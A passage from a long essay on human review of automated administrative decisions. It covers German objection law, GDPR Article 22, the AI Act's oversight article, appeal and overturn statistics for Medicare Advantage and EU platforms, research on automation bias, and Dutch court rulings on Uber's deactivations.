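The exceptions are wide, though. An objection has no suspensive effect in four main situations:

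- The authority is demanding taxes or other public charges.
- A police officer has given an order that can't wait. The courts treat traffic signs and traffic lights in the same way, so a driver can't object to a red light and drive on.
- Another statute removes the effect for a particular kind of decision.
- The authority orders immediate execution because of an urgent public or private interest. It normally has to explain that interest in writing.

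In each situation, the affected person can ask a court to suspend the decision. The court weighs the interests on both sides and considers whether the objection is likely to succeed. If the authority has already carried out the decision, the court can order it to reverse what it did, for example by returning a seized car. German law therefore allows a late override, but as a fallback when the suspension has failed.

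The exception for particular statutes matters most for somebody like Ruth. When a German jobcentre withdraws or cuts basic income support for job-seekers, section 39 of Book II of the Social Code removes the suspensive effect. The payment stops, and the claimant has to go to a social court for an emergency order. The American justices thought a prior hearing indispensable for much the same people. New York's practical argument for stopping payment first applies here too, because a jobcentre that pays an ineligible person for months will struggle to recover the money, while a landowner who loses can still take down the shed. The two legal systems differ on who should bear that risk when the claimant is poor.

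Suspension also can't help someone whose request was refused. Suspending the refusal of Marie Noon's Medicaid application would have left her still without coverage. She would have needed an order to provide coverage provisionally, which is a much bigger request. Where software assigns places jointly, as with the three schools, suspending Ben's placement also holds up Carl's.

German law also requires authorities to hear a person, in most cases, before issuing a decision that burdens them, but section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets authorities skip this when they produce decisions with automatic equipment. Section 35a allows *fully* automated decisions only where a statute permits them and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. Together, these sections keep a human in the harder decisions and let an agency process routine ones without hearing anybody first. The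 objection then has to replace the missing hearing. That seems reasonable only where the objection suspends the decision, and some statutes remove that effect.

### A human only afterwards

The best-known European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This is partly a requirement of prior human involvement. The Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

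But the prohibition has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, or if the person has explicitly consented. EU or national law may also authorise full automation, but that law must contain suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, Article 22 requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights would be of little use before there is a decision to contest, so in practice they are rights to human review after the decision.

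Article 22 doesn't suspend the decision while a person waits for human review. The GDPR generally gives an organisation one month to answer a request, and two more if the request is complex, so the official who opened Ruth's file in the fourth week would have been on time. Article 18 comes closest to a suspension. It lets a person who disputes the accuracy of their data have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. In principle this might keep a wrong wage record out of the next payment run, but it doesn't reverse the decision the agency has already made.

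The Court of Justice made the prohibition harder to avoid in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a bank refused a woman a loan because of her score, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it took no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to turn to, because the bank couldn't explain the score.

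SCHUFA changes when a decision counts as having been made. If the score is itself the decision, a bank employee who signs the refusal letter an hour later may be acting after the decision was made. A company therefore can't escape Article 22 just by placing a person at the end of the process. It must show that the person did not draw strongly on the score, and the judgment sets no numerical threshold for "strongly".

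Britain, by contrast, now normally provides for human review after a significant automated decision rather than before it. Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR required a human beforehand unless an exception applied. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. These keep the general prohibition on automating significant decisions only where the decisions use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Organisations may automate other significant decisions on nearly any lawful basis if they tell people about them, let people make representations and contest the outcome, and let them obtain human intervention.

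The new text defines a solely automated decision more clearly, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Under guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, wrote for the old Article 22, a process is not solely automated if someone weighs up and interprets the result *before* applying it to the individual. A review after a complaint comes too late to meet that description. It can satisfy the duty to offer human intervention, but it doesn't change whether the original decision was solely automated.

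The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which full automation is allowed. It would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract, a term lenders and insurers have argued about for years, even if a human could have taken the same decision. The safeguards would stay, so in practice more decisions would move from human involvement beforehand to human intervention on request.

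### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design *high-risk* systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI used to grant or withdraw essential public benefits, to admit pupils to schools and to score most people's credit. Ruth's program would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, a distinction the GDPR doesn't make.

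Among other things, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Would it be enough to let an official reverse a decision after it has been carried out?

The wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives some support to the view that human review can come after a decision takes effect. The article calls for people to be able to disregard or "reverse" a system's output. A person can disregard an output before anyone acts on it, but "reverse" naturally describes undoing something that has already taken effect. The article sets no deadline, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It explicitly requires prior approval in one case. When a system identifies people remotely by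 their faces or other bodily features, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (EU or national law can relax this for police, border and asylum work.) The inclusion of this specific rule suggests that the legislators did not intend to require human approval for every output of every high-risk system.

The purpose of Article 14, however, suggests that human review should come before a decision takes effect. Human oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and nobody can prevent a harm that has already happened. The article also covers reversing an "output", such as changing "ineligible" back to "eligible", but it doesn't mention reversing the consequences of that output, such as missed rent.

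The better reading is probably that the power to reverse a decision after it takes effect can help satisfy the requirement, but is not enough by itself when serious harm comes quickly. If a system sets next year's school places in March, an official who can reverse an assignment in April has a real chance to prevent harm. But if a system stops a benefit on the night of the decision, an official who sees the case a month later has no real chance to prevent the harm. This reading is based on the text of the law, and no court judgment supports it.

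A judgment may take some time, because the duties don't apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, Article 14 won't give people in Ruth's position a right to demand an override. It governs what the system lets its overseers do, and a separate article requires the organisation using the system to appoint competent overseers.

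### The privacy regulators' position on timing

The world's data protection authorities have been more direct about timing than most legislators. The Global Privacy Assembly's 2025 resolution states that oversight should happen when the overseer can still agree with a decision, contest it or mitigate its potential impacts, and that oversight is "unlikely to be meaningful or effective if recourse is only available after the impacts". The arrangements that Article 22 permits for contracts and consent would often fail this standard, as would the new British default, but a German objection that suspends the decision would meet it.

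The resolution doesn't change any of those laws. In its operative part, the regulators undertake only to promote a common understanding, share good practice and encourage better tools, and they urge organisations to appoint capable overseers. The sentence on timing comes earlier, in a list of considerations, "some or all" of which may be relevant. The United States Federal Trade Commission abstained. Ruth couldn't sue anyone for ignoring the resolution, though a court might cite it as evidence of what regulators think "meaningful" means.

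The Assembly also accepts that some systems make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to monitor each one. Where meaningful oversight "may not be possible" for this reason, it suggests that organisations consider alternatives, such as analysing samples to see whether the process works as expected.

This concession is risky because an organisation chooses how many decisions to automate and how fast to carry them out. HMRC could have sent its enquiries in smaller batches and kept its experienced staff on the payroll check. The resolution contains a better option for such cases, which is to design the process so that decisions above a certain level of risk go to a human before any action follows. For instance, an agency could let software renew claims on its own but require an official to review every proposal to stop one before it takes effect.

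## How many wrong decisions does an appeal correct?

Where the law provides for human review only afterwards, the affected person usually has to ask for it. Ruth's claim would have stayed closed if she hadn't phoned. How much an appeal system repairs therefore depends on how many people get as far as asking, as well as on how good the reviewers are. A simple formula combines the stages:

**F = n × c × r × s**

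*F* is the share of the total loss from wrong decisions that appeals repair, if every wrong decision causes the same loss. The other letters stand for:

- **n:** the share of wrongly treated people who learn of the decision in time to contest it;
- **c:** the share of those people who do contest it;
- **r:** the share of their contests that succeed;
- **s:** the share of the loss that a success restores.

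Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency wrongly stops 1,000 payments and each mistake costs the claimant £100. 900 claimants find out in time (*n* = 0.9), and 108 of those appeal (*c* = 0.12). About 86 win (*r* = 0.8), and each winner recovers £70 because nobody refunds the bank charges (*s* = 0.7). Although four out of five appeals succeed, the winners recover about £6,000 of the £100,000 lost, so F is 0.9 × 0.12 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 6%.

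The next table raises one factor at a time to its maximum and leaves the others alone.

| Change | F |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| Everyone learns of the decision in time (*n* = 1) | 6.7% |
| Every appeal succeeds (*r* = 1) | 7.6% |
| Success restores the whole loss (*s* = 1) | 8.6% |
| Everyone who learns of the decision appeals (*c* = 1) | 50.4% |

The share of people who appeal is the smallest factor, so it has the most room to grow. Even if the agency hired perfect reviewers and fully compensated everyone who won, it would repair less than 11% of the loss, because only 108 of the 1,000 people reach a reviewer.

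The factors in the formula affect each other. A faster review restores more of the loss and may encourage more people to appeal, but many new appeals may lengthen the queue. The formula is still useful for finding the weakest stage.

### Refusals by American health insurers

Unusually detailed figures on appeals are available for Medicare Advantage. Medicare is U.S. government health coverage, mainly for people over 65, and Medicare Advantage plans are a private alternative that the government also pays for. A plan can require *prior authorisation*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. A patient whose insurer refuses has to pay, go without or appeal, so the refusal takes effect before anyone reviews it.

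Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. Insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least partly, or about 9% of all refusals.

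Not all of these refusals are automated. Insurers use AI tools to support their reviews, but AI alone is not allowed to refuse a Medicare Advantage claim, as WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026) explains. The figures don't separate refusals that software proposed from those that staff reached on their own, so they are weak evidence of how often algorithms are wrong. They are better evidence of how patients respond to a refusal letter, which may look similar whether a person or a program made the decision.

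The newest figures leave out the factor that matters most. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that patients appealed. But the federal rule behind these figures doesn't make insurers publish how many appeals they received. (The 2025 figures cover only large insurers and non-urgent requests, so the fall from 81% to 67% need not mean that appeals became less successful.)

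Appeals overturn more refusals for some kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general, examined requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after an illness or operation. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals.

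| Refusals | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Reversed, out of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | about 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | about 17% |
| Medicare run by the government, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | about 2% |

None of these figures measures *s*, the share of the loss that winning restores. Margaret Hvatum, a 70-year-old with a weakened immune system, had relied on the same medicine for more than a decade when her new insurer refused to cover it in January 2026. HealthDay's *She Struggled To Get A Lifesaving Drug* (2026) reports that she missed several weekly doses, caught an infection and spent a night in a hospital that charged more than $18,000. A reversal could pay for her next dose and perhaps the hospital bill, but it couldn't undo the infection.

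### Complaints about online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced appeals on a much larger scale. The law gives users at least six months to file a free complaint with a platform that removes or hides their post or suspends their account. In two years platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions, or 30% of the 165 million that users contested, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Much of this moderation is automated, but the totals also include decisions by human moderators.

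The rate was higher in the latest half-year, the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that the largest platforms reported themselves for that period. The platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million of the original decisions, or 39%. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of these totals.

That leaves about 27.6 million complaints that failed in six months. Users can take these to independent out-of-court bodies, but very few do. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body of this kind, received just over 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, according to Courthouse News. (In Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, the Commission's count of cases that such bodies reviewed is only a little over 1,800, presumably on a narrower basis.)

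People who take their appeal further often win. The Appeals Centre overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions in its first report, covering November 2024 to August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). The Centre also complained that platforms cooperated inconsistently, so some of those wins may come from cases the platforms hardly defended.

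We can't calculate F from the platform totals either, because they omit decisions that users accepted or never noticed, and without those we can't calculate *c*. The speed of an appeal also matters. A user who gets a suspended account back after a month has recovered most of what they lost, but a post about an election is worth little if it reappears after polling day.

### What can we infer from an overturn rate?

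The 81% overturn rate covers only refusals that patients appealed, and patients who appeal may have much better cases than those who don't. Out of 1,000 refusals in 2024, patients appealed 115. Insurers reversed 93 of these and upheld 22, and nobody reviewed the other 885. If every patient had appealed, insurers could have reversed anywhere from 93 to 978 refusals. The overturn rate alone isn't enough to narrow that range, or to conclude that insurers get 81% of all refusals wrong.

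In 2019, insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed refusals, according to KFF. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts reviewed 247 of them, and where the question was medical, a panel of three physicians had to agree that the patient needed the treatment. The inspectors estimated that 13% of the week's refusals concerned requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 19%. The overturn rate on appeal was therefore about six times the estimated error rate.

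The same sample comes closest to giving a real value for the formula. The 13% corresponds to 1,631 refusals in that week. Three months later, insurers had reversed an estimated 343 of them, or about a fifth, mostly because patients or doctors appealed. The estimate is rough because the sample was small. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong refusal that was appealed, so *r* was effectively 1, but most wrong refusals still stood because no one had appealed them. If a reversal restores 70% of the loss, as in the invented example, F is about 15%.

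(Whether all 1,631 were "wrong" is open to some argument. Insurers may apply clinical criteria of their own, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and the inspectors found the official guidance too vague to say which of these criteria were allowed.)

As Justice Powell noted in *Mathews*, a reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. A doctor may have sent in missing documents with the appeal, for example. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of refusals, and insurers overturned at least 6% of all refusals, about twice the 2.8% that the inspectors found to be both wrong and reversed. The two figures cover different sets of insurers, but the gap suggests that many successful appeals included new information.

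The overturn rate also depends on who conducts the review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This is not so in Medicaid or the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces, where insurers overturned only 47% and 43% of appealed refusals in 2025. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at the first appeal because an outside check could follow. If so, a high overturn rate is partly a sign that the appeal works.

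A high rate still means that a good number of people at first went without something the insurer later agreed to provide. Patients with similar cases can infer that an appeal is worth filing, and inspectors can use large differences between insurers to decide where to look. For admissions to rehabilitation facilities, the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

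### Why people don't appeal, and who appeals least

Some people never get to choose whether to appeal. They may not know about the decision or learn of it too late, as happened to many people in Michigan whom an automated system accused of unemployment fraud. Others know about the decision but do not know they can contest it. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) reports that many American patients are in this position, and the Appeals Centre also criticised platforms for doing little to tell users about their rights. Wording can be an obstacle too, and in earlier KFF research, a quarter of insured adults had difficulty with terms their insurer used.

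In *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday studied why people who knew they had lost didn't ask for a review. They interviewed people in England whom local councils had refused help with homelessness. Some didn't know they had a right to a review. Others doubted that the council would judge its own decision fairly, or were worn out by the application. Human officials made these decisions, but distrust and exhaustion can also deter people from challenging a decision made by software. Replacing caseworkers with software may increase the distrust if claimants suspect that the same program will conduct the review.

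An appeal also takes time and sometimes money. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning what to do, complying with the demands, and coping with the stress. They argue that these burdens fall hardest on people with the least money, education and health. The majority in *Goldberg* had a similar worry about people who lose their welfare, and a short deadline makes the problem worse.

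Help with an appeal can make a difference. The Los Angeles Times reports that an insurer refused several times to cover a liver transplant for Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with a rare cancer. Her husband thought they had nothing left to try, but she won after a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters took up her case. One success isn't evidence of a general effect, but cheaper letters would at least raise the share of denials that people appeal, which is the factor with the most room to grow.

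Insurers report totals for whole contracts, not for each type of patient, so their figures give only indirect evidence about who appeals least. The share of refusals that patients or doctors appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. In the nursing-facility figures, insurers refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. These residents probably struggle to challenge refusals, because many are too frail to appeal without a relative or doctor acting for them.

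Assuming equal losses also overstates F when people who lose more are less likely to appeal. Suppose half of the wrongly treated claimants have savings, lose £50 each and appeal 20% of the time. The other half have no savings, lose £150 each because missed bills lead to charges, and appeal 4% of the time. The average appeal rate is still 12%, but those who appeal account for 8% of the money lost. With the other factors as before, F falls from 6% to 4%.

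### Do low appeal rates show that most decisions are right?

Few people appeal partly because few have anything to complain about. In the 2019 sample, about 87% of the refusals were right by Medicare's rules, and patients who were wrongly refused seem to have appealed more often than the rest. But F covers only the wrong decisions, so an agency can be right 87% of the time and still leave four-fifths of its mistakes in place.

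Other figures suggest that some people with good cases don't appeal. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that patients appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet the overturn rate stayed above 80%. If most of the people who hadn't appealed earlier had hopeless cases, the overturn rate should have fallen as more people appealed. The rules and the mix of treatments also changed over those years, so this is only weak evidence.

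Such figures are hard to interpret, as government-run Medicare shows. In 2022, patients and suppliers appealed 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 64% of the time. For scheduled ambulance trips, they appealed about 20% and won 26%. The equipment figures could mean that thousands of people with good claims to a wheelchair gave up, or that only those with the strongest claims appealed.

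Re-examining a random sample of uncontested decisions would help show what share of wrong decisions appeals correct. Say an agency stops 10,000 claims, 1,000 people appeal, and 800 win because the agency had made a mistake. The agency then has an independent reviewer check 300 of the 9,000 uncontested cases, chosen at random. If 30 are wrong, there are probably about 900 wrong decisions among the uncontested cases (roughly 600 to 1,200, allowing for chance), and appeals have corrected fewer than half of all the mistakes. If only three are wrong, appeals have corrected about 90%, even though the appeal rate and the overturn rate are the same as before.

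Such a check can also expose mistakes that software repeats. In its 2022 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General describes an insurer whose payment system picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist, so the therapist appeared to be out of network. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspectors asked for the file. It then paid the $108 claim and reported that the same error might have affected 163 others.

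Re-reading the file doesn't always reveal a mistake, because a careful inspector might well have found no error in Ruth's before she sent in her bank statements. HMRC's Child Benefit check is more informative because HMRC asked every suspended claimant for evidence. It found that 59% were eligible, which is a minimum because some eligible families may never have replied. To find out how many mistakes its appeals miss, an agency would have to contact a random sample of the people who never complained, help them gather their documents, and decide their cases again.

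## Does the human reviewer judge the decision independently?

A review helps only if the reviewer is prepared to disagree with the first decision. By the time an official opens Ruth's file in the fourth week, it consists mostly of the match that led to the program's decision, and the agency has already left her out of two payment runs. Leaving her claim closed takes less work than restarting it, which requires the official to find the mistake, arrange £360 in arrears and in effect tell colleagues that they got it wrong.

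Psychologists distinguish several reasons why the official might go along with the program. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, whatever its source. *Automation bias* is the tendency to defer more to an answer because a machine produced it. People with this bias miss errors even when they have the information to detect them, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). People may also be reluctant to change an existing state, partly because they mind harm from inaction less than harm from action (*omission bias*).

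All of these leave a wrong decision standing, so we need a comparison to tell them apart. Suppose four groups of 100 officials judge Ruth's case, with the same evidence presented differently to each group. The numbers are invented.

| What the officials see | Officials who decide against Ruth |
|---|---|
| The evidence alone | 20 |
| The evidence and a clerk's advice to stop the claim | 30 |
| The evidence and the same advice from a program that is right as often as the clerk | 40 |
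| The evidence and the program's decision, with payments stopped three weeks ago | 55 |

Ruth loses ten votes when officials see any earlier answer. Some of that loss may reflect reasonable trust, since a clerk who is usually right is worth listening to. Another ten officials defer only because the advice comes from a program, and 15 more only because the agency has already acted on it. Research on human reviewers has mostly compared the first row with the third, so it concerns review before a decision is carried out.

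### Judging before and after seeing the machine's answer

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an early flight-simulator experiment on automation bias. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer failed to flag a problem, they missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for participants who had to watch the instruments themselves.

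*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps for people to make up their own minds first, using 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, and they took no longer over the task. But they agreed with it less whether it was right or wrong, so they rejected more of its good advice as well as more of its mistakes.

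Recording a first answer also lets researchers see when advice makes someone's answer worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists judged tissue samples with and without AI advice. In about 7% of cases, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. This didn't happen more often under time pressure, although their answers did move closer to the wrong advice. Overall, the specialists did better with the AI than without it, so an average improvement can hide cases in which the human check failed completely.

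A more thorough remedy is to hide the AI's answer from the people judging the case. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without the AI's influence. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, in tasks such as medical diagnosis and predicting rearrest, this worked better than showing people the AI's advice. It also worked better than showing them advice with an explanation, except where the people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

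An appeals office can give an official the evidence and the claimant's statement before showing the program's reasons. But the official will still know what the program decided, because claimants appeal only decisions that go against them. To hide the decision too, the office would have to mix appeals with uncontested cases in one queue, including claims that the program allowed to continue.

Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to catch. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending choices with advice either from an AI that discriminated or from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow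 either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. This experiment also tested review before a decision took effect, but the difficulty probably carries over to review afterward, because discrimination often shows only as a pattern across many applicants and an appeal reviewer usually has one file.

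These results don't show that people always defer to machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earn more by finishing quickly. All of the four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that computer-generated risk scores have at most a very modest effect on judges and finds no evidence of over-reliance. In one study it covers, by Stevenson and Doleac, the effect of the recommendations shrank over time.

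### Does it matter that the agency has already acted?

The best evidence on reviewer independence comes from research that didn't involve machines. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students allocated a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions to back, while others heard that a predecessor had chosen. After the chosen division did badly, the students had another $20 million to allocate. Those who had made the first choice gave the failing division about $13 million, while the others gave it about $9 million. People defend a failing decision more strongly when they made it themselves, which is a good reason to send an appeal to somebody new.

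A reviewer with no history in the case may still prefer to leave the decision in place. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) tested 51 people on several tasks. In one, they chose a value for a person's education level, then saw an automated suggestion that contradicted it and could change their answer. Only five switched to the suggestion, too few to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. In another, they could leave a missing income blank or fill in a plausible figure, and they showed a robust preference for the blank. No one's benefits depended on these answers, and leaving a value blank can be the honest choice, so we can't tell from the study how large the effect would be in a benefits office. It does show that people can resist a machine's advice and still be reluctant to act.

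Officials also respond to which mistakes get them into trouble. In professional tennis, players can challenge an umpire's call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system then gives the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), a paper about baseball umpires, describes a study by Almog and colleagues of how this changed tennis umpires' calls. The umpires made fewer errors on close calls overall, but they began to call more balls in, which Almog and colleagues attribute to how unpleasant it is to be overruled. In tennis the machine reviews the human, but a benefits office can create a similar imbalance when humans review the machine. If managers investigate every official who restarts a fraudulent claim and no official who leaves an eligible person unpaid, officials are likely to leave claims closed.

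None of these experiments compares the third row of the table with the fourth. An agency could do so cheaply by giving officials the same set of old files and telling half the officials that the payments had already stopped. Until then, the evidence supports a delay effect in roughly the direction the table suggests, but it doesn't establish the size of that effect.

### Can a human check excuse a bad algorithm?

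If people are unreliable checkers, laws that depend on them may do harm as well as fail to prevent it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The least demanding policies restrict *solely* automated decisions, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require meaningful human input. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them, and that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty program on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes, then blame the official who misses them rather than the program or the company that sold it.

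Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using it. He thinks no amount of human oversight makes an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticise the reasoning behind such policies. They call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists engineers used to make of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that a program can't handle unusual cases and adds a person, because people can. But the person may not be able to use that skill in the new role. An official who interviews claimants will often recognise a payroll mix-up, but will recognise very few when given 200 flagged names a day and shown only the match.

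Crootof and colleagues ask lawmakers to specify the human's role, without taking a side on whether people or algorithms should decide. They list nine possible roles. Besides correcting errors, a person may take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, carry the liability, or slow the process down. A reviewer can listen respectfully to Ruth and still be poor at finding typing errors, so an agency that needs both skills should check for both.

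Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgement at the moment an algorithm produces its output. The most important reply to him is that an appeal comes later, when the claimant can bring information the program never had. With Ruth's bank statements, the official doesn't need unusual independence of mind to disagree with the program. The Medicare Advantage inspection is consistent with this, since insurers reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that a patient or doctor had appealed.

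Experienced staff can also catch errors before a decision takes effect. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate, using a computer-generated risk score as an aid. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what happened when a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) later found that the workers narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. A smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was right, but the workers clearly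 weren't simply accepting the scores.

These replies weaken Green's claim about what human reviewers can do more than his claim about how agencies use them. An insurer whose reviewers correct every mistake they see can truthfully point to its appeals process, even if most wrong refusals are never appealed. Green's approval stage would address that problem better than another reviewer would, but it can't settle Ruth's case. An agency therefore needs both an approval stage and human reviewers.

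### What the Dutch courts treated as token involvement

Judges have had to decide what counts as real human involvement because European data protection law restricts solely automated decisions. The leading dispute involves Uber, whose software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud by drivers. Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Uber said its staff had investigated each case first.

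According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber explained that a specialised team looked into each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court believed this explanation and accepted the process as "meaningful human intervention".

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the team worked in Kraków and that nobody there had spoken to the drivers. Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also found no case in which the team had contacted a temporarily blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the fourth driver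 lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible enough.

The two courts heard much the same description of the procedure, but the appeal judges wanted evidence of what the employees had contributed in these particular cases. Two signatures weren't enough, and internal rules requiring staff to consider other facts didn't prove that they had done so. This test is sensible but incomplete, because an interviewer can ask a driver for his side and then confirm whatever the software found. As Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the EU guidelines also require somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision.

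On the same day, the same court ruled in a case about drivers' access to data held by Uber's competitor Ola, including the "fraud probability scores" it assigned them. The court held that Uber and Ola couldn't use trade secrets to refuse all explanation. Drivers were entitled to know which factors had counted and roughly how much, in enough detail to understand the reasons for a decision. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions. A company that adds a real but minor human step may therefore owe the driver less explanation, even though the software still largely determined the decision.

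In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling that entitled the drivers to their information. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that had received the original complaint, says that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary blocks for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating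 driver suspensions*. A separate collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, challenges how Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

The Dutch authority also proposed a stricter general test in draft guidance from March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Under the proposal, reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case warrants it. The requirement to use it matters because an organisation chart can show that reviewers have this authority, but not whether they exercise it.

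### Feeling in control

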